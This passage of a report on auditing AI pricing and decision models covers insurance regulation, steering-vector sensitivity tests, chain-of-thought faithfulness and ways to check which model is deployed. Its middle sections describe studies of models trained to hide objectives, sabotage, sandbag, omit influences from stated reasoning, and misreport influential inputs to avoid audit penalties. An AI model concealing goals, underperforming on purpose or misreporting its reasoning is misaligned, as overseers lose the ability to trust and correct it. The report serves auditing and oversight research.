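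Five years after the law passed, insurers in Colorado still did not have to report whether their models had passed such a test. Even when they do report, outside auditors may see little of the material, because the law makes it confidential and protects it from subpoena. The commissioner may still publish aggregated or anonymized data.

### New York's guidance

New York's Department of Financial Services took a less prescriptive approach in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024. Under the letter, insurers that use outside consumer data or AI to decide whom to insure and what to charge should first check for a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If they find one, they should determine whether it has a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. Even if it does, they should search for a less discriminatory input or method that would meet their business needs.

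The letter suggests several measures but sets no pass mark. One is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of favorable decisions by another's. If an insurer approves 60% of a group's members and 80% of non-members, the ratio is 0.75. Insurers may choose other measures, so an auditor should ask which ones the insurer calculated and when it chose them.

The search for alternatives is the most useful part for an outside auditor. Under the traditional review, the invented insurer could defend its area relativity by showing that claims cost 50% more in area B. In New York, it would also have to consider whether another method could meet its needs with a smaller effect on the group. The premiums of $890 and $1,110 are an obvious alternative, and the auditor could ask the insurer to show how many customers it would lose by charging them, or how much less accurate its prices would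 be.

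## Examining a language model's internals and stated reasons

The tests for proxies need a fixed list of inputs, which a language model that reads applicants' emails doesn't have. A paired-prompt test can vary only a few of the words that convey an applicant's gender. The model may also respond differently to a characteristic stated in the text than to one it infers, so a test with "Gender: female" in the prompt may not show how the model treats an applicant called Abby.

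An auditor with white-box access can avoid this problem by changing the model's internal representation of a concept instead of the words in the input. Without that access, an auditor can at least read the reasons the model gives for its decisions.

### Shifting a concept inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in these numbers. An auditor can add the right list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations and make the model behave as though the text were more feminine, for example, without changing any words.

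Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, turned this technique into an audit. For gender, it has four steps:

1. Run the model on feminine, masculine and neutral texts and record its activations. Score each text by how strongly the model itself associates it with one gender, and calculate the direction that separates the two, giving more weight to texts with stronger scores. Use a second set of texts to choose the layer and set the scale.
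2. Take explicit mentions of gender out of the test cases, for example by changing "Gender: female" to "Gender: unknown".
3. For each case, remove whatever gender signal the activations still carry, then add a chosen amount back.
4. Repeat this for eleven amounts, from masculine (−1) to feminine (+1), and fit a straight line to the model's outputs. The slope is the sensitivity score.

In symbols, the third step replaces the activations *h* with

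*h*′ = *h* − ρ*v̂* + λ*v*

where *v* is the steering vector, *v̂* is the same direction with a length of 1, ρ is the strength of the gender signal already present, and λ is the amount the auditor adds back.

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a 44% chance of being a bad credit risk at λ = −1, 40% at λ = 0 and 36% at λ = 1, a slope of −4 percentage points per unit of λ. If the bank promised to ignore gender, the slope should be close to zero, and the auditor should decide how close before running the test. The estimates at λ = −1 and λ = 1 differ by 8 points, twice the size of the slope, so the slope isn't directly comparable with the gap between men and women in a paired-prompt test.

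### Four simulated decisions

Cyberey and colleagues tried the method on four invented tasks and compared it with ordinary black-box tests.

| Task | What the model read | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | One remark by the defendant, in African American or mainstream white English | Convict or acquit; life sentence or death |
| Credit scoring | 1,000 profiles of German loan applicants | Good or bad credit risk |
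| College admission | Grades, activities, recommendation letters and a first name | Admit or not |
| Medical diagnosis | Exam questions about a patient | One of four answers |

All of the models had seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. On admissions and medical questions, both methods mostly found gaps of less than one percentage point. That is reassuring, because a method that found bias everywhere could not distinguish biased cases from unbiased ones.

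The methods gave conflicting results on credit scoring. The table shows by how many percentage points being female, or a shift toward the feminine, changed the probability of a "bad" rating.

| Model | Gender stated in the profile | Steering | Steering, with a direction from other texts | First names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.3 |
| Ministral | −1.2 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −2.9 |
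| Fin-Llama3 | +1.1 | −3.7 | −2.2 | −1.8 |

An auditor who changed only the gender field would have concluded that Llama 3.1 hardly responds to gender. Fin-Llama3, a version of Llama adapted for finance, appeared to treat women slightly worse, while steering suggested the reverse. Every method gave a figure between −0.9 and −1.8 for a fourth model, Qwen2.5.

The last column is the best evidence that the steering results reflect a real effect. Cyberey and colleagues removed the gender field and gave the same applicants first names that US birth records list for only one sex. These names, which are ordinary inputs, produced gaps much closer to the steering results than the gender field did. But when the researchers also included names that are at least 90% male or female, the gap for Llama 3.1 fell from 4.3 points to 1.3. A name that is 95% female conveys gender almost as clearly as one that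 is 100% female, so the single-sex names may also differ in some other way, such as the ethnicity they suggest.

The name test needed only black-box access, so an auditor without the model's weights could have found the same gap by choosing better test cases. However, they might not have known that the first test was inadequate.

The trial results are harder to interpret. This table shows the change in the conviction rate for Black defendants compared with white ones, again in percentage points.

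| Model | Dialect only | Race stated | Steering, direction from dialect | Steering, direction from other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 | +2.7 |
| Ministral | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 | +1.8 |
| Saul, a legal model | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 | +4.6 |

The two black-box tests disagree, but both could be right, because a model may compensate when the prompt states a defendant's race and not when the prompt hints at it. Cyberey and colleagues instead treat the disagreement as a sign that such tests are unreliable. The dialect test uses a cue that a real defendant would supply, and in three of the four models it points in the opposite direction from steering. Cyberey and colleagues confirm their steering results with ordinary text only for credit scoring, so their figures for trials are much weaker evidence. For the legal model, the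 two directions gave scores that differ by a factor of four, probably because the directions came from different layers.

### Did the shift change only gender?

Adding numbers to a model's activations could easily disturb more than one concept. To check this, Cyberey and colleagues measured how much each of the other inputs influenced the credit decision before and after the shift. They used the first-order Sobol' index:

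index of *j* = variance of the average output at each value of *j* ÷ total variance of the output

For the invented insurer's price formula, the index is 0.49 for driving record and 0.49 for area. The remaining 0.02 comes from their interaction, because the formula multiplies them.

Steering appears to have left the models' use of applicants' financial information largely intact. Disrupting it should have changed the indices for inputs such as credit history and savings, but steering changed the index by at most 0.01 for the five most influential inputs in each model. Stating the applicant's gender changed it by up to 0.02, and adding a first name by up to 0.07.

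This is good evidence that steering didn't change how the model uses the listed inputs, but it can't detect a concept that isn't on the list. The sentences used to find the gender direction described stereotyped traits, so the direction may include something like "caring" as well as "female". Similarly, a direction found from dialect may include informality. Finding the direction again from a second set of texts helps, because the two directions are less likely to include the same unintended concept. An auditor could also shift the activations by the same distance in random directions. If that changed decisions as much as the gender shift did, the sensitivity score would be weak evidence that the model relies on gender.

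### From an artificial shift to ordinary use

A high sensitivity score shows that the model's decisions would change if the gender signal changed by a given amount, but not that real applications differ by that amount.

Suppose the invented insurer's email-reading model has a sensitivity of $100, so moving from one end of the scale for group membership to the other changes the premium by $200. If members' real emails average 0.15 on the scale and non-members' average −0.05, the signal accounts for only about $20 of the gap between the two groups' average premiums. The auditor can test this estimate by removing the signal from real emails without adding anything back. If the gap shrinks by about $20, the model was relying on the signal in ordinary use.

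A low score doesn't rule out reliance on a concept or its proxies either. The method assumes that a concept lies along a single direction, and Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts need several. The model could also respond to a proxy that lies outside the direction. If the model raises the price for emails from area B because of where the writer parks, it might never represent group membership, and the auditor would still need claims data to judge the result.

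### The hidden-objective exercise

Steering requires the auditor to choose the concept in advance. In the 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues mentioned earlier, Anthropic tested whether four teams could find a model's hidden objective without being told what it was. Developers often train a model on scores from a second model, called a reward model, which has biases. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the target model had learned to exploit those biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

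Three of the four teams found the objective, all except the one limited to black-box access. One technique from the exercise was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model may reveal in the user's role what it has learned to hide as an assistant.

Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a rerun of the exercise with AI agents in place of the human teams. A single agent solved it 13% of the time, often failing because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. The most useful tools were those for examining the model's internals and for searching its training data. In one example, an agent found signs in the internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. The success rates may be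 too high because Anthropic had also used the exercise to develop the agents.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a way to translate a model's activations into readable text, which could help outside auditors because they rarely get a company's training data. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), an agent with this tool found the source of a model's hidden behavior without the training data. But the paper also notes that the translator is itself a full language model, which can add inferences that were never in the activations. If the translation describes the audited model as "thinking about the applicant's religion", an auditor should treat this as a reason to test whether the model relies on religion, not as a finding that it does.

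### AuditBench and other successors

In *AuditBench*, the most thorough follow-up in 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used 56 models instead of one. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviors and trained it not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

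| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that wrote many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that had the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that forced the model's replies to begin in many different ways | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

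The three best tools don't examine the model's internals, but they require more control over the prompt than many commercial services allow. The agent did worse with honesty steering than with no tool, because steering often made models report faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them.

One of the 14 behaviors is close to the use of a prohibited input. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. An auditor would have no reason to vary the user's employer, and the agent rarely found this behavior through chat. But when the helper had the model write users' messages, the model made up users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16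 on another. An auditor could use the same technique to choose which inputs to vary in a counterfactual test.

The success rates depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51% of the time on models that learned their behavior from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded 22% of the time on models that learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. On the easier models, tools for examining internals raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of model a company's product resembles, so an auditor can't use these rates to estimate the chance of missing something.

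A method for auditors who can retrain the model did better on a narrower test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that clearly displayed their hidden behavior, so the result is little evidence that the method can uncover weak or rare behaviors.

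In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues gave a human auditor and an AI agent five models, three of which had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). The auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had collected clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over about 2,100 conversations hid it. The human found that evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Averages could easily hide a few openly discriminatory decisions in an audit of thousands.

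The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder game, in which some of the models deliberately underperformed on tests. The auditors had to classify five models, and random guessing would typically get two or three right. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that they classified one correctly with black-box methods and lie detectors, and two once they could also retrain the models.

All of these exercises used behaviors that researchers had implanted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviors will also help with ones that arise naturally. A company's model is more likely to have learned to rely on race from ordinary training data than from thousands of examples designed to teach it to do so.

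*How to train your model organism* (2026) comes closest to an audit of inputs. It planted race, gender and age bias in models that made clinical decisions, and an AI agent then tried to discover the bias in each of 163 models. The agent succeeded most often with race and least often with age. Its black-box success rate correlated at 0.79 with how often a model's written reasoning openly used the bias. The agent may therefore have found many of the biases because the models wrote them down, in which case the method would fail on a model that relies on race without mentioning it.

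### Testing stated reasoning with hints

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If that text reliably included everything that affected the answer, an auditor could simply search it for prohibited inputs. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning acknowledges it:

acknowledgment rate = changed answers with reasoning that acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers the hint changed

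In the best-known study of this kind, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation is no more trustworthy than a short one. When Chen and colleagues trained models with rewards for exploiting hints, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

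Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and hints that each pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a hint written into the text made a model switch to that answer. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size.

The results also varied with the type of hint and the method of counting. One method first searched the reasoning for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three AI judges. The other used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

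| Hint | Word search and panel | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 69% | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 97% | 54% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 60% | 70% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 81% | 78% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 88% | 79% |
| All five | 83% | 70% |

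A model can mention the professor's opinion, say that it will work out the answer independently, and then give the professor's answer with other reasons. The word search counts that as an acknowledgment. Similarly, a hiring model might note an applicant's age and then attribute a rejection to "lack of energy". An auditor searching for mentions of age would find one, but would still have to test whether age changed the decision.

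The overall rates also depend on the wording of the hints. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75% of the hints in Young's experiment, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgment. The difference is too large to treat either number as a property of the model. An auditor who wants to know how often a company's model mentions what influences it should insert cues into that company's own prompts.

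Auditors should also ask for the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found the hint acknowledged in about 88% of the reasoning but only 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this gap as suppression, but a model that only has to pick an answer may leave out the hint because nobody asked for an explanation. Either way, a customer or auditor who sees only the final answer would miss the acknowledgment.

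Omissions also occur without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports each answer with a different argument.

Companies publish too little for outsiders to compare newer frontier models on chain-of-thought monitorability. As of November 2026, no leading developer reported a comprehensive set of tests for it, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but use different measures, and Google DeepMind does not report results systematically in its safety framework reports. Outsiders can do some of this work, as Mayne and colleagues showed by testing 18 frontier models.

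### How an audit can reward silence

An auditor can also ask a model to rate how much each input affected its decision, then check the ratings with counterfactual tests. Each check takes several queries, so the auditor may focus on the inputs that the model rates as important. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that this gives the model an incentive to hide influential inputs by rating them low.

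In their setup, an input's true influence Δ is the probability that replacing it changes the answer. The model reports a number *p* between 0 and 1. The auditor tries *n* replacements and penalizes the squared difference between *p* and the share of answers that changed. The expected penalty for an audited input is

(*p* − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ) ÷ *n*

The second term is noise from the small number of replacements, and even an honest model has to pay it.

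Suppose replacing an applicant's age changes the decision half the time, and the auditor tries three replacements. If the model honestly reports 0.5, its expected penalty is 0.083. If it reports 0, the expected penalty is 0.333. But an auditor who follows the model's ratings will never check an input rated 0, so a model that dishonestly reports 0 avoids the penalty. If the auditor instead chooses which inputs to check without looking at the ratings, the expected penalty for the honest report is a quarter of the penalty for reporting 0.

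Zhang and colleagues calculated the best strategy for a purely self-interested agent, using results from five language models on four sets of questions. When the auditor used the ratings to choose which inputs to check, the agent falsely reported that 36.9% of inputs had no influence. The other 63.1% appear to have had none, which would mean the agent hid every input that mattered. When the auditor ignored the ratings, every report was truthful. Reserving 10% of the checks for inputs chosen without regard to the ratings made about 98% of reports truthful.

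Reserving 10% won't always be enough. Under the paper's formula, if every input changes the answer half the time and the auditor tries three replacements, the reserved share has to exceed 25% before honest reporting does better than complete silence. With ten replacements, about 9% is enough, because noise lowers the results of honest reports less.

Current models don't seem to work out this strategy by themselves. When Zhang and colleagues showed the models the expected reward for each possible report, the models almost always chose the one with the highest reward, whether or not it was honest. They adapted much less when told only the audit rule. The problem may be more urgent with companies, because their managers can work out the strategy without being shown the rewards. If an insurer knows the auditor will test only the inputs the insurer lists as important, it has the same reason to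 leave one out.

One of the paper's examples also shows why auditors should read their test cases. A question described a job interview in which Helen did badly on math and John did well, and asked who was good at math. The model answered "John" and rated gender as having no influence, but its answer changed when the researchers altered the candidates' identities. Swapping Helen and John also changes who did well, so even a fair model should change its answer, though the researchers present the change as hidden reliance on gender. Swapping the descriptions of their performance should also have changed the answer, but the results show that it didn't. At least one of the alterations probably didn't do what the researchers intended.

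### Which explanations deserve weight

When a model's explanation mentions a prohibited input, that is much stronger evidence that the model used the input than an omission is that it didn't. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that age affected a particular rejection, and the model mentions age in 25% of the decisions that age affects and in no others. If the explanation doesn't mention age, the probability falls only to 7.7%. If the model instead mentioned age in 90% of the decisions it affects, an omission would lower the probability to 1.1%. The auditor therefore has to measure how often the model mentions inputs that affect its decisions before giving an omission any weight, and a rate measured with obvious hints will probably be too high for subtle ones.

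Reading many explanations can reveal an input the model relies on, even when each explanation is unreliable. If age affects 100 decisions out of 1,000 and the model mentions it in 2% of those, the chance of at least one mention is about 87%, provided the mentions are independent. The auditor should therefore ask for the complete reasoning from a large sample of real decisions, and a person should read the most suspicious examples.

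A mention doesn't prove that the model relied on an input either, because a model can mention an input that had no effect. Ratings and explanations deserve weight when they correctly predict what the model will do in a case it hasn't seen. If a lending model says it rejected an applicant because she had been in her job for only three months, the auditor can resubmit the application with five years instead. If the model still rejects her, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. If it accepts her, her time in the job mattered, but her sex may have mattered too, because the model might have accepted a man with three months in the job.

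The auditor should therefore choose decisions at random and run a second test on the prohibited input for each, whether or not the explanation mentions it. With access to the weights, the auditor can add a third version that leaves the application unchanged but removes the gender signal inside the model. If that version also reverses the rejection, and removing an unrelated signal of the same size does not, the auditor has strong evidence that gender affected the decision, whatever reason the model gave.

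## Checking that the audited model is the one in use

All of these tests examine the model the company makes available. The results apply to customers only if the same model, with the same instructions and data, makes decisions about them. Insurance regulators check this by calculating what customers should have paid under the stated rules and comparing that with what they paid.

### Recomputing every price

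Before Hunstad could simulate changes to the inputs' weights, California's insurance department had to reproduce the existing prices. It ordered the state's eleven largest car insurance groups, and one large insurer of high-risk drivers, to supply the rating information for each customer. Together, the twelve had about eleven million customers, roughly 80% of the market. Staff programmed each insurer's complete pricing rule, calculated the premiums and compared them with those the insurer reported charging. Where the two differed, staff resolved the discrepancy with the insurer.

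If a rule reproduces nearly every premium, any undisclosed input probably affects only the few it gets wrong. At the invented insurer, an accident-free driver in area B should pay $1,080. Suppose some of these drivers paid $1,134 and others $1,026. Dividing by $1,080 gives 1.05 and 0.95, the values of a missing relativity. The auditor can then look for what the drivers with each value have in common.

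Hunstad doesn't report how many discrepancies the staff found, or whether the mistakes were in the insurers' systems or the department's programs. The insurers also supplied the customer information and the premiums. An auditor who relies on a company's own records won't notice, for example, that the company has wrongly recorded an accident.

### Re-pricing a sample of policies

Regulators more often re-price a sample of policies during a market conduct examination, an inspection of how an insurer treats its customers. The 2017 edition of the NAIC's *Market Regulation Handbook* sets the tolerated error rate at 7% for claims handling and 10% for other areas, including pricing. Examiners draw a sample of 116 from 10,000 policies. An insurer passes with six or fewer errors, because a sample would contain so few only 4.7% of the time if the true error rate were 10%. A seventh error triggers a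 second sample. The sample size hardly depends on the size of the insurer, and is still 116 for 50,000 policies.

These tolerances suit clerical mistakes but are too loose for checking a promise about inputs. If an undisclosed input affected 1% of policies, a sample of 116 would miss it about 31% of the time. Even if the examiners found one or two cases, the insurer would still pass.

The Arizona Department of Insurance's *Report of Target Market Conduct Examination of National General Insurance Company* (2020) applied a general error tolerance of 5%, but no tolerance for errors in a procedure or form. An auditor checking a claim that a model does not use a prohibited input should also allow no exceptions, because one confirmed use disproves the claim.

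The Arizona examiners reviewed 300 policy files and found that National General had used several inputs it had never filed with the state. The company then searched its own records for other affected policies.

| Input missing from the filing | Sampled files affected | Policies the company identified |
|---|---|---|
| Discount for new car insurance customers | 95 of 100 | 55,749 |
| Age of the car | 55 of 100 | 4,886 |
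| Accident forgiveness | 34 of 200 | 1,058 (refunds only) |
| Age of the motorcycle | 3 of 100 | 199 |

The motorcycle input was within the tolerance, at 3%. But the company found that it had overcharged motorcyclists by nearly $15,000 in total, going back to 2011, and the department decided that the company had failed the standard after all. None of these inputs was sinister, and the new-customer discount only lowered premiums. But an outside auditor would have treated the filing as the official list of inputs, and it had been incomplete for years.

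Such failures are common. Insurance Journal (2014) listed unfiled rates and misapplied rating factors among the ten most frequent criticisms of US property and casualty insurers in these examinations. California fined Mercury $1 million after examiners found unfiled rates among many other violations (Insurance Journal, 2015). In Washington State, Geico scored 24,000 policyholders with a credit model that the regulator had not approved, although the company said only about 900 of them were worse off (Insurance Journal, 2006).

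### When the model is right but the decision is wrong

Arizona bars insurers from using a bankruptcy more than seven years old in a credit-based insurance score. The Arizona Department of Insurance and Financial Institutions' *Report of Market Conduct Examination of Mutual of Enumclaw Insurance Company* (2024) describes a demonstration in which a model correctly left out these older bankruptcies when it calculated a score. An audit of the model alone would have ended with that finding.

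But the insurer did not recalculate the scores when customers renewed. If a bankruptcy was six years old when the insurer ordered the score, it could still raise the premium two years later. Examiners found the problem by comparing the dates of the bankruptcy, the score and the renewal. Of 300 car insurance renewals with a bankruptcy on record, 49 relied on a bankruptcy older than the limit. The insurer has ordered new scores at every renewal since March 2024.

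An earlier examination shows how long it can take to check a simple statement about an input. Progressive told the department in April 2022 that it had audited itself and found no bankruptcies over seven years old in its pricing, but supplied no evidence. When examiners asked for the bankruptcy dates, the company replied several times that its credit vendors didn't provide them, then reported in November that they did. It later estimated that extracting the dates for 49,930 policies would take six months or more.

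The Arizona Department of Insurance and Financial Institutions' *Report of Market Conduct Examination of Progressive Advanced Insurance Company* (2023) concluded that Progressive had broken the law, largely because it had no way to tell when a bankruptcy became too old to use. Progressive argued that the law did not require it to update credit histories at renewal. The examination didn't establish how many of the 49,930 customers had paid more because of an old bankruptcy. An auditor could save months by asking at the start for one real customer's file and having the company show where the information entered the system and what removed it.

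### Replaying an AI system's decisions

To rerun a language model's decision, an auditor needs a record of the model version, all the text the model received, the settings, the random seed and the output. A hash identifies the version more reliably than a name, because a company can update a model without renaming it. The hash is a short code calculated from the model's weights, and in practice any change to the weights produces a different code. An auditor who notes the hash during the audit can check whether it appears in the record of each later decision.

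A replay may not match the original output, even with a perfect record. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the arithmetic language models normally use gives slightly different results depending on the software and on how the server groups its requests. If such a difference changes one token, every later token can change too.

When the output is a price, the auditor can replay the case 20 times and check whether the recorded price lies within the range of the results. If the audited model made the decision, the recorded price is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 21 prices, so it will fall outside the range about 10% of the time (2 ÷ 21). A much higher rate over many decisions would suggest that a different model or different instructions were used.

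Replaying a decision takes about as much computation as making it did, but replays depend on records that the company keeps. The company can make those records more credible by sending the auditor a hash of each day's log that evening. It then can't alter an entry without the auditor noticing. The auditor should also compare a sample of entries with the letters and quotes that customers received.

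### Testing which model an interface serves

Without logs, an auditor can still test whether a system's answers look like those of the stated model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines the problem for customers who pay for one model but may get another, such as a smaller model from the same family. A good test should rarely flag an honest provider or miss a substitution.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test for auditors who have a trustworthy copy of the model. The auditor sends a prompt to the provider once and to the copy many times, uses the copy to score all the answers, and notes where the provider's answer ranks. If the two models are the same and the copy gives 99 answers, the provider's answer is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. Over 200 prompts, about 20 of the provider's answers should then fall in the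 lowest ten ranks, and 40 would be too many to plausibly attribute to chance.

In one experiment, a substitute model, Google's Gemma 2 9B with less precisely stored weights, supplied only some of the answers. The rank test detected this more reliably than other methods. Such mixtures can also be innocent, since companies often test an update on part of their traffic. Suppose an updated model handles a fifth of requests, and 30% of its answers fall in the lowest ten ranks. The auditor should then expect 28 such answers from 200 prompts, instead of the 20 expected without the update, which is hard to distinguish from chance. With 800 prompts, the auditor should expect 112 instead of 80, which is a clear difference.

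The test costs little to run, but outsiders can get a copy of the model only if the company has published the weights. For a closed model, an auditor with temporary access could collect many answers to a secret set of prompts and later compare them with the deployed system's answers. Any difference might come from new instructions or settings rather than a new model, so it is a reason to investigate further. A pass applies only to the interface and period tested, and doesn't show which model decided a particular customer's case.

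### Proving that a model produced an output

A cryptographic proof can connect a model to a single decision. The company first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights in the way a hash does. With each output, it then supplies a proof that

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*)

where *y* is the output, *F* is the model's calculation, *W* is the committed weights, *x* is the prompt and *r* is a random seed that the company did not choose. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

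Sable, the system Solberg built, proves every step of the calculation, including the random choice of each token and the point at which the reply stops. One graphics processor needs 92.5 seconds to produce the proof for a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Producing the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents. The proof is 135 megabytes, and an auditor can check it in 19 seconds on one processor core.

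The proof covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The company therefore has to serve this version to customers, and the auditor has to run the other tests on it. Each of Sable's proofs also reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model. Solberg intends the current system for open-weight models.

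FlashProve, a 2026 system from Anthropic, keeps the weights secret. According to Solberg, it has produced proofs of about 19 megabytes for outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion parameters. By default, a proof covers only the most likely token after a passage of 1,024 tokens, and FlashProve does not check random sampling. This could be enough for a lending model that answers "yes" or "no" in one token, but many real prompts are longer than 1,024 tokens.

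Less thorough proofs can be much faster to produce. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a calculation and then reveals the values along one path through the network. An older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a complete calculation by Llama 2 7B. The lightweight proof leaves most of the calculation unchecked, so it provides weaker evidence about any one output. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of the model separately, so many machines can share the work. Its proofs are about 7 kilobytes per layer, but that figure is for layers up to 768 numbers wide, much narrower than a frontier model's.

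Trusted hardware avoids the cost of these proofs. The processor itself certifies which code it ran, and the auditor has to trust the hardware.

A company could commit to the full record of each decision when it makes the decision, then prove only those the auditor later chooses. At 6.4 cents each, 3,000 proofs would cost $192. If the auditor chose the decisions at random and all the proofs passed, the auditor could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of decisions came from something other than the committed model.

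A valid proof does not establish whether *x* was the customer's real file or whether the company followed the model's recommendation. The proof would still be valid if the prompt contained a purchase history that the company had promised to ignore. The auditor therefore also has to read the prompts and compare the outputs with what customers received.

### Evidence the company cannot prepare

Companies can tailor the evidence they give auditors. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues showed that it is hard to tell from a model's answers alone whether they have been altered, so an auditor needs information that does not come from the company.

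Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, studied an auditor who already knows the correct answers to a set of cases. The auditor measures whether the company's answers treat two groups equally, and also whether they are as accurate as a competent model's answers should be:

*L*(*m*, *D*) < τ

Here *D* is the auditor's set of cases, *L* is the model's error rate on them, and τ is the highest error rate the auditor will accept. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that this check offers no protection if the company knows what the auditor knows. The auditor should therefore collect the cases privately and keep them secret.

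They simulated audits with 100 to 5,000 cases. When the task was to recognize smiles in photographs, the amount of unfairness that could escape detection fell to zero as the number of cases grew. In three other simulations, including two with models that predicted employment from census data, some unfairness could still escape detection. The results differed because smiles are easy to recognize, so honest models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a low τ. Car insurance claims are hard to predict, so accuracy would be a weak check on an insurer.

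Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also mention a case they consider ideal but unrealistic, in which the auditor has answers that the deployed model gave outside the audit. This is quite realistic for prices, because customers have their bills. An auditor could collect several hundred bills before contacting the insurer, then ask it for prices in the same cases. A pricing formula should give the same premium for the same case, even though claims involve luck, so the insurer would have to explain every difference.

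Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that a joint study by Meta and independent scientists drew criticism because Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently during the research than before it.

Testing more cases in a single audit helps less than one might expect. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far a deployed model could depart from the audited one while still agreeing with it on every audited case. In the worst case, the gap between two groups' approval rates can grow by at least

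(*N* − *B*) ÷ *s*

where *B* is the number of audited cases, *s* is the size of the larger group, and *N* is the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if reversed. With 5,000 people in each group and half of each group approved, *N* is 5,000. An audit of 500 cases then leaves room for an increase of 90 percentage points, and an audit of 2,500 leaves room for 50.

Real models are less flexible than the formula assumes, and the increases in the paper's experiments were smaller. The formula also assumes that the auditor never checks the model again. If the auditor later sampled 250 decisions at random from each group, the estimated gap would have a standard error of at most 4.5 points, so a 90-point gap would be obvious. A modest sample of real decisions after the audit is therefore more useful than a much larger test beforehand.

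Auditors should take the later samples without warning. The NAIC handbook normally gives insurers at least 60 days' notice of an examination, but regulators can skip the notice if advance warning might lead to the destruction of records or if a delay would harm policyholders. If a company uses a model other than the audited one on one day in ten, an auditor who checks 20 random days has a 12% chance of missing it, and one who checks 30 has a 4% chance. Private auditors can't arrive unannounced, but they can negotiate the right to pick decisions from the log without notice, or submit applications through ordinary accounts as mystery shoppers do.

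Auditors should also try to get the same fact from two independent sources. In the Progressive examination, one credit vendor reported finding nothing in its contracts that limited bankruptcies to seven years, which gave the examiners a reason to doubt the company's assurance. When a company rents its AI model, the provider's invoices can serve as the second source. If the company says that one model made all of its million decisions, but the invoices list 200,000 requests to another model, the auditor should find out what those requests were for.

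### Models that recognize a test

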